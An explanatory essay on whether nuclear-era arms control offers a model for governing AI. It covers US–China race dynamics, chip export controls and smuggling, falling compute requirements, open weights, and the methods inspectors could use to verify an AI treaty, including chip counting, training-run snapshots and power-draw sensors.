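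Governments have often signed arms control agreements that don't provide for inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. They did this at a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, using the university's database. From strongest to weakest, the levels were verification by an independent body, unchecked reports from the states themselves, consultation when someone raises a concern, and no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, had no oversight.

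They write in a heading that 40% of "all regulated weapons" lack oversight, but they counted agreements rather than weapons. A minor pact between two neighbours counts as much as the NPT. The figure also does not show whether states kept their promises, and some agreements may have had no inspectors because states had little reason to cheat. Their count over time is more worrying for AI, because governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

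Wan and colleagues stress that in the strongest agreements, each side had a great deal to lose from cheating it could not detect. They also conclude that verification requires trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, but rivals who trusted each other would hardly need inspectors. The United States and China may be approaching the point where each has a great deal to lose from undetected cheating on AI. So far they have mostly agreed on things that each wanted anyway. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings notes that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already favoured the policy.

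### Is there a prize for coming first?

The case for racing is strongest if the winner takes everything. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he thinks the prize is very large.

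Some analysts, however, think that spies would soon copy any breakthrough, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the competition is not a race. If the loser kept half of what the winner gained (W = 0.5), a mutual pause would hold in the simple game once C passed about 0.7 instead of 2.3. Persuading leaders that they could tolerate coming second could therefore help a treaty as much as persuading them that AI is dangerous.

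Even if AI offered a decisive advantage, that would not clearly favour racing. Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, expect that rivals would have reason to attack first, so assuming such an advantage makes the race more dangerous even as it makes racing seem necessary.

Analysts disagree about whether a close race favors an agreement. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two countries are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes most sense then, because it preserves the existing balance of power. Both can be right, because equal rivals can more easily agree on fair terms but each also has more to gain by secretly breaking them.

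These models also treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, which is a large assumption for the United States, where private companies decide what to build and lobby against rules they dislike.

### Would a two-tier bargain last?

An AI agreement modeled on the NPT would have to specify which countries belong to the upper tier. If only the United States belonged, China would almost certainly refuse to join. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. Such threats might get China to negotiate, but they would be less reliable for keeping it in an unequal agreement, because China could meanwhile build its own supplies and then leave.

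An upper tier made up of the United States and China is more plausible. Both could want to keep the most dangerous systems away from smaller states and terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Other governments, most of which could not build a frontier system anyway, might accept this in return for a share of the benefits.

However, a country that had promised to stay behind in AI might see its companies lose business to foreign competitors with every new model. By contrast, a country without nuclear weapons does not become poorer each time a nuclear power builds another warhead. The leading AI countries would therefore have to keep increasing the benefits they shared, without helping the others build the systems they had renounced.

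Such a bargain would also leave out the developers most likely to build an uncontrollable system. The NPT restrained other countries but did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. To deal with loss of control, the United States and China would have to accept limits on their most advanced projects, and neither would do so unless the other accepted the same limits. A treaty could still set different rules for other countries, but the United States and China would need equal duties, like those the CWC places on its members.

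## Does AI have anything like enriched uranium that can be controlled?

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. A developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model, very few companies can make them, and the buildings that house them are visible in satellite images. But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has hardly changed since 1945. And once somebody publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Chip controls can probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months or a few years, but they are unlikely to delay it for decades, as nuclear controls have helped to do with nuclear weapons.

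### What makes bomb material controllable

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no improvement in design has removed that need. A country starting from nothing usually needs years to build the plants that make either one. The owner can weigh the material and lock it up, and a theft of 25 kg would leave that much missing from the stock.

The amount needed for a bomb is also very stable. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has since disclosed that 4 kg can be enough, so a rule built around 8 kg in the 1970s is still usable, if somewhat generous. Governments can also remove or dilute existing material. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and by 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of it from old warheads into fuel for American power stations.

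Most civilian users of nuclear technology don't need bomb material. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes this as a hard line between peaceful and military work, which AI lacks. A country can buy reactor fuel and run a power station without enriching or reprocessing anything itself, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The line is less clear than the article suggests, because France and Japan have separated plutonium for use in power stations, and centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4% can also enrich it to 90%.

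### How exporters work together

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own licensing laws. One list covers items made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and centrifuges. In 1992, after inspectors saw how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had imported for its secret programme, members added a second list of goods that also have non-nuclear uses, including certain machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength steel. They also agreed to sell the specialised items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

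The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. In the early 1980s Iraq was making mustard gas and nerve agents from chemicals it had bought abroad, many from Western companies. Each government had its own list of restricted exports, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed harmonising the lists, and the governments first met in 1985. The group now has 43 members, including the European Union, but Russia and China are not members.

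Suppose a trading company orders 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes that can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The manufacturer must apply to its government for a licence. Officials investigate the buyer, find no ink factory and refuse. They then tell the other members, who have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. Members also have "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter has reason to think they are for a weapon.

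Neither group can make its members comply. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule, although India had never joined the NPT. China joined the group in 2004 and has since supplied reactors to Pakistan, arguing that earlier agreements covered them.

### How chips compare

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
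| Supply | A few countries make them, in quantities that inspectors track | A few companies make millions a year |
| Difficulty of making them | High, but Pakistan and North Korea managed it | Very high for the best chips, lower for weaker ones |
| Needed for | Every nuclear weapon | Training every frontier model; far fewer to run one |
| Amount needed | Nearly constant | Falls every year for a given capability |
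| Civilian use | Limited | Nearly all use is civilian |

The best argument for controlling chips is that their supply chain depends on single companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which makes it more concentrated than the supply of enriched uranium has been for decades. China's attempt to build its own supply chain shows how hard it is to do without the existing one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would have the processing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

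Even this overstates what China can make alone. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Chinese factories are also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

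Large data centres are also hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Using Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips were inside, they concluded that the three buildings already running had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

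The method has wide margins of error. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000, and the pictures show cooling equipment rather than chips. It would be a poor way to check a precise limit, but a government can use it to detect that a rival has built something very large.

A site with 7% of the capacity of the world's largest can still train a powerful model. If all of Horinger's chips worked on a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier example, it would take:

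10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

Huawei's less mature software would stretch this, perhaps considerably, but the calculation shows that China has enough compute for a run of this size. The size of its compute deficit matters a great deal in predicting who will win a race, but it can mislead if some capability becomes dangerous at a fixed amount of compute, because the danger then depends on whether a country has that much.

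A cluster of 20,000 H100s is less than 0.1% of the processing power Nvidia will ship in 2026. Similarly, 8 kg of plutonium is the same share of what passes through a large reprocessing plant in a year. But unlike plutonium in solution, chips are separate items that inspectors could count.

Chips have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The main controls are American, with Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chip-making machines, and they target China, which has no say in them. The nuclear controls lasted partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted them. A government acting alone can also change its policy quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues against looser rules, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

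### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips are small, valuable and legal to own almost everywhere, so smugglers can hide them in ordinary trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, does not claim that the gap proves smuggling, and two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying a product differently. If the whole gap was smuggled chips, $3 billion would buy 75,000 of them at $40,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's recent B300 costs. The real shipments were probably a mix of older models, and a server contains more than chips, but this quantity is the same order of magnitude as Horinger.

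Customs officers have caught very little by comparison. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars that the paperwork described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case that October. Together, the two seizures were worth less than 1% of the suspected trade. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that Chinese companies openly advertise restricted Nvidia chips and that one offered to ship servers from Malaysia to Russia.

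Prosecutions are slow as well. In 2024, American investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on suspicion that it had routed Nvidia chips to China. No charges were public by December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), and most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

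A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to chips in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for the year. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets both routes. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. They also need one for chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to know how well this will work. A data centre's owner can cut off a customer who rents chips, which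 gives regulators an advantage they lack with smuggled chips, since nobody can switch off an ordinary chip after it has been smuggled.

Smuggling also undermines chip controls less than it would nuclear controls. A single shipment of 25 kg of enriched uranium could complete a bomb. Someone training a frontier model on smuggled chips needs thousands of them, plus a building, a power supply and engineers, so controls that stop most shipments can still cause real delay. But evidence from Malaysia suggests that a well-funded buyer in China could have accumulated enough chips for a large data centre in two years.

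### The amount needed keeps falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, through better designs, better data and better training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold improvement each year. If that continued, the requirement after *t* years would be:

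FLOP needed after *t* years = FLOP needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

The table gives the compute required for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the number of H100s that could finish the training run in 145 days.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 20,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 740 |

Chips are improving too. Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each, so by the third year about 300 of them would be enough. That cluster would draw less than a megawatt and fit in an ordinary office building, where satellites could not identify it by its cooling towers. Bomb designers took decades to cut the plutonium they needed from 6 kg to 4 kg. At a threefold improvement each year, AI developers would make the same proportional saving in under five months.

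A treaty could lower its compute limit every year to keep up, but within three years it would have to monitor start-ups and universities as well as the few giant companies it began with. A limit of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a fifth of the compute that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, used more recent data and a slightly different measure, the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later,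 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

This is the price of using a model after someone has trained it, and it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. Putting 13 in place of 3 in the formula above would therefore exaggerate how fast a training limit goes out of date. The lower prices still weaken chip control in a different way, because somebody who gets hold of a model's weights needs less and less hardware to put it to work on a large scale. (The economist Alex Tabarrok draws a reassuring commercial conclusion from the same data. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper as well.)

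Chips still matter as AI becomes more efficient, because leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and have far more chips. The most capable model of any given year will therefore probably still come from a very large data centre. Controlling chips can give governments a period when only a few developers have a new capability. This helps when defenders can use the time, for example to repair software flaws that the new model finds. It helps less against a danger with no ready defence, because many more people will later be able to obtain the capability.

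In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but accessible, he suggests the model used for genetic engineering instead. On the figures above, the same capability could move from one category to the other in about three years.

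### Weights and methods cannot be recalled

The example model described earlier took 20,000 chips to train, but its one terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so one or two racks of servers could run it. An open-weight model therefore lets anyone with that much hardware skip training, which is the step that chip controls make difficult. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the weights can also be copied and sent to other countries for almost nothing.

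The best open models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months.

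Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer. A general index may also be a poor guide to a particular danger, since an open model could match the leading models at writing software but remain well behind them at designing a pathogen, or the reverse. But if the lag is similar for dangerous capabilities, a chip agreement that allowed developers to publish weights would protect the world from each new one for less than a year. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

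A ban could cover only future models, because copies of existing ones are already on computers in many countries. Published methods are just as hard to withdraw. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released the encryption program PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government, which then treated strong encryption as a munition, investigated him for three years. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export and scan. The government dropped the case in 1996 and lifted most of its encryption controls in 2000. Vermeer advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI.

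An argument over secrecy broke out again in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and much else. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one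 country or a few companies.

Restricting access makes sense while a finding is secret, since it gives engineers time to replace the weak systems. But anyone with a similar model can look for the same weakness without stealing anything. Announcements on 3 December about cryptography prompted Raschka to measure how far behind the open models were. If open models catch up within a few months with the models that made these discoveries, the secret may not last much longer than that.

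### The case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, base their June 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses, has no "excludable" input (one whose owners can keep it from others), and gains strategic value gradually.

Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI can be useful in almost any industry. They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics doctorate, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. However, a doctorate takes years to earn, while a copied model can help a million people at once. Governments also already control some widely useful goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts machine tools and vacuum pumps, and the Australia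 Group restricts ingredients of ink. But controls on such goods affect more people, and a rule on chips affects hospitals and film studios as well as AI developers. Advocates reply that they could exempt small purchases and regulate only very large clusters, which works as long as dangerous models need clusters that large.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about excludability has held up less well for chips than for everything else. They called the dominance of a few firms temporary and cited the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips. Both points are reasonable, but about 15 months later Epoch AI still expected Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Bomb material is not perfectly excludable either, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. Their argument is much stronger for algorithms and trained models, which people can copy without limit. Horowitz and Kahn also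 warn that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, countries will have less need for large stocks of restricted chips, and no small group of suppliers will be left to control.

The last difference they draw is in what a country gains. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs, as with an engine or an aircraft carrier. This makes it hard to say what an AI agreement should forbid, since there is no obvious point at which a country has acquired the dangerous capability. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Particular dangers can also have thresholds. For example, a model that gets a novice nine-tenths of the way to a working nerve agent may cause no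 deaths, but a slightly better one may cause many.

The answer also depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. Dan Hendrycks, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tighter export controls, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the non-proliferation part of the plan was "not about restricting access to other superpowers", which he thought would be harder. He said the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it. Keeping large clusters away from terrorists and small states is more realistic than keeping them from China. But terrorists and small states are also the most likely to rely on models that others have published, so controls on weights may matter more for them than controls on chips.

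Chip controls can at best delay China's AI development. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility that tighter American measures could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can cause this kind of delay, and say the real policy question is how to use it. Nine months might be enough to fix a good deal of vulnerable software, but it is far less than the time governments took to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was about twelve years.

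## Could inspectors verify an agreement on AI?

Inspectors could count a country's declared AI chips with methods that already exist, and much more exactly than the IAEA can measure plutonium. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have published several methods for this, and some did well in small tests in 2026, but nobody has shown that they work across a whole data centre whose owner wants to cheat. Hidden sites are the weakest point in verification. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, but one with 1,000 looks much like a hotel or a hospital from above.

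### What the nuclear record suggests

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed how inspectors had policed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each area, he found no known major failure by the strongest widely used verification system. No country is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The global network of sensors for nuclear explosions detected all six North Korean tests.

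Earlier, weaker safeguards, which lacked an Additional Protocol, did worse and repeatedly missed secret plants, including those in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Safeguards with a protocol have hardly been tested. Baker could find only one country, Iran, that seemed to be pursuing a weapon while applying a protocol. The clean record of these safeguards could therefore mean that they deterred cheating, or that hardly any country wanted to cheat.

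Baker also roughly estimated the cost of chip inspections. He assumed that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of finding at least one of those chips. Even if the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, inspectors would have to examine at most 580,000 a year. By his count, the IAEA checks about 165,000 items and seals. Epoch AI has counted about 20 million frontier AI chips, and at that number the same formula gives fewer than 5,000 checks a year. Baker thought the interruptions from chip inspections would cost no more than 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

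His optimism came with two conditions. Engineers would have to develop affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without revealing secrets. Governments would also have to start with a limited system that they could tighten quickly once they had the political will. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew this way. The IAEA inspected research reactors before power stations, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Inspectors also learned to work close to secrets without seeing them. Under New START, for example, they counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid the warheads' design.

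### Counting declared chips

Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they count fuel assemblies at an ordinary power reactor, and manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip. Chip accounts therefore avoid the measurement error found in plutonium accounts. If the owner lists 100,000 chips and one is missing from its rack, the owner has to explain where it went.

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 are missing or altered. A random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a good chip, and *n* checks all land on good chips with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, inspectors need to bring that probability down to 0.05:

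n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

If 0.1% of chips are bad, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to find one. The number of checks depends almost entirely on the share of bad chips, not the total number of chips, so a fixed number of missing chips becomes harder to notice as the world's stock grows. A thousand missing chips are 1% of 100,000 but 0.005% of 20 million, and finding one at that lower share would take about 60,000 checks.

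*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used similar reasoning to estimate how many staff an international agency would need. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) Shavit wanted a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. He assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 1,300 of these could finish the run in a month at full speed, so inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, or about four every working day, the agency would need 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. If the limit on training runs were ten times as high, inspectors would need to make about a tenth as many checks.

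On a visit, inspectors would give the owner a list of serial numbers, ask to see the matching chips and look for signs of tampering. An owner who did not want foreigners in the building could send the servers to a neutral site after removing the parts that store data. An owner who could not produce a chip might claim it had just left for another site, so Baker suggested making each site keep its chips for a minimum period before shipping them on.

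*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. Servers around the world would send signals to the chip, and the time each reply took would limit how far away the chip could be. But the chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Physical inspection does not have this problem, and Scher and Thiergart think it could start immediately if governments allowed it.

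Getting that permission is the main obstacle. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) matched 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. She considered how complex each would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Of the three tools she discussed in detail, she gave a low rating to a compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre, because no organisation has the authority to demand one. She gave a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI companies, because companies already publish some information about their models.

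Krawec gives her high rating to a shared database of public information, such as company announcements, research papers and shipping records. The IAEA has a similar system for nuclear news, which collects new items twice a day for analysts to review. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. But her ratings reflect how easily somebody could start using a tool more than how much it would reveal. A government that wanted to hide a data centre would leave it out of its voluntary reports and try to keep it out of the news.

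### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to train a prohibited model. A data centre offers fewer clues to its use than a chemical plant does, because its owner can switch from permitted to prohibited work without changing the equipment.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and training records | How a developer trained a model | Published design | Owners might tamper with chips or forge records |
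| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | On sale, but with known flaws | A capable government could probably defeat them |
| Limits on network speed | Whether chips could train together | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | New training methods may send less data |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Designs on paper | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
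| Electrical sensors | Whether a chip departed from its declared work | Small laboratory tests | Owners could corrupt the reference recordings |
| On-site inspectors and auditors | What records, equipment and staff reveal | Available now | Labour-intensive, with gaps between visits |

Shavit's design is the most complete attempt to reconstruct what happened on a chip. It has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, the chip's built-in software pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce, and stores this where the owner cannot change it.
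2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one.
4. They re-run parts of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those weights. Re-running all of it would cost as much as the original.
5. If the transcript is genuine, they can work out how much compute the developer used, examine the data and test the finished model against the agreed rules.

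The snapshots have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. An owner who has a chip for months can probably defeat its built-in software, so Shavit relies on inspectors to spot the physical damage this usually causes. He lists reliable tests for forged transcripts among the problems that researchers still have to solve. A determined cheat would also train on exempt chips. Shavit's design needs these exemptions because owners use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and nobody had a good way to tell which chips were training AI.

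In 2023, Baker also expected most of the reporting on AI chips to come from the chips themselves. Two years later he was much more cautious. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that the security features in current chips were unlikely to withstand a determined government. Nvidia and others sell chips with "Confidential Computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Intel reported that in 2024 researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. China would also have little reason to trust a chip designed in America to report accurately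 on American AI.

Baker and his co-authors therefore rely more on separate devices that both sides could examine. They describe six "layers" of verification: features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could provide some evidence even if the others failed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start soonest, while the technical layers need years of work. That timescale is the main change from the 2023 study, which had treated secure chip inspection as something engineers could develop in time.

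#### Protecting secrets

Re-running a company's work means handling its weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and his co-authors propose doing this in a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers so it could be sure that nobody had rigged the test. To keep anything from getting out except an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", the host would control the outer room, block radio signals and examine everything that left. This is stricter than managed access at a chemical plant, where inspectors can see the equipment. Baker and his co-authors still listed building such a cluster as an unsolved challenge in 2025.

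The monitoring devices could be used for spying or sabotage. Both countries would have to agree on a simple, public design, and the host could take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nothing had been added.

#### Network limits and taps

Limits on network speed would expose much less of a company's work, because inspectors would have to check the cables but not the code. Groups of chips training one large model have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a chatbot sends out only text. For the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier, one full set of updates is a terabyte, as large as the weights, but a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but giving them an outside connection only fast enough for text.

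A network tap would record a sample of the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for inspectors to examine later. The recordings would be of little use unless both governments trusted the gateway, and inspectors could not read encrypted traffic unless its owner shared the key.

#### The 2026 tests

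The most encouraging experiments measure electricity, because the current a chip draws varies with its work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran a language model, and fitted software to flag anything unlike those recordings. He then hid short bursts of training among the declared work. The software detected all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

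Two other teams had trained their software on examples of forbidden work. By Kimpson's account, Gargiulo and Kulp identified AI training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari with 98%. When the operator used a disguise that was not in the examples, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although an extra check raised Gargiulo and Kulp's results to at least 98%. Kimpson's method should handle unfamiliar disguises better because it flags everything not on the approved list, but he did not test the disguise that had caused the other teams the most trouble.

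His method also depends on reference recordings that contain only declared work. Kimpson set the alarm using 340 five-second samples of declared work. When he added 18 samples of training, the software missed all of the best-disguised training run. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to watch the owner make the recordings, and later run some hidden training of their own to test the alarm.

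Monitoring a data centre would be much harder than monitoring a single chip running a model of 168 million parameters. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once. A large training run should set off that many, but a routine software update might too. A real AI company also serves many models, and inspectors would need a recording of every kind of permitted work.

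Sensors can also help inspectors estimate the most computation that could have gone unreported. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation consistent with a set of power readings. The bound becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work and measure its power use.

#### Auditors and the off switch

Inspectors and auditors can already visit data centres, read records and question staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It also describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. At the top level, auditors would make short-notice visits, destroy sample chips to examine them and monitor continuously for deception. Brundage and colleagues judged this not yet feasible, so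 a careless company is easier for auditors to catch today than a government that has prepared for the visit.

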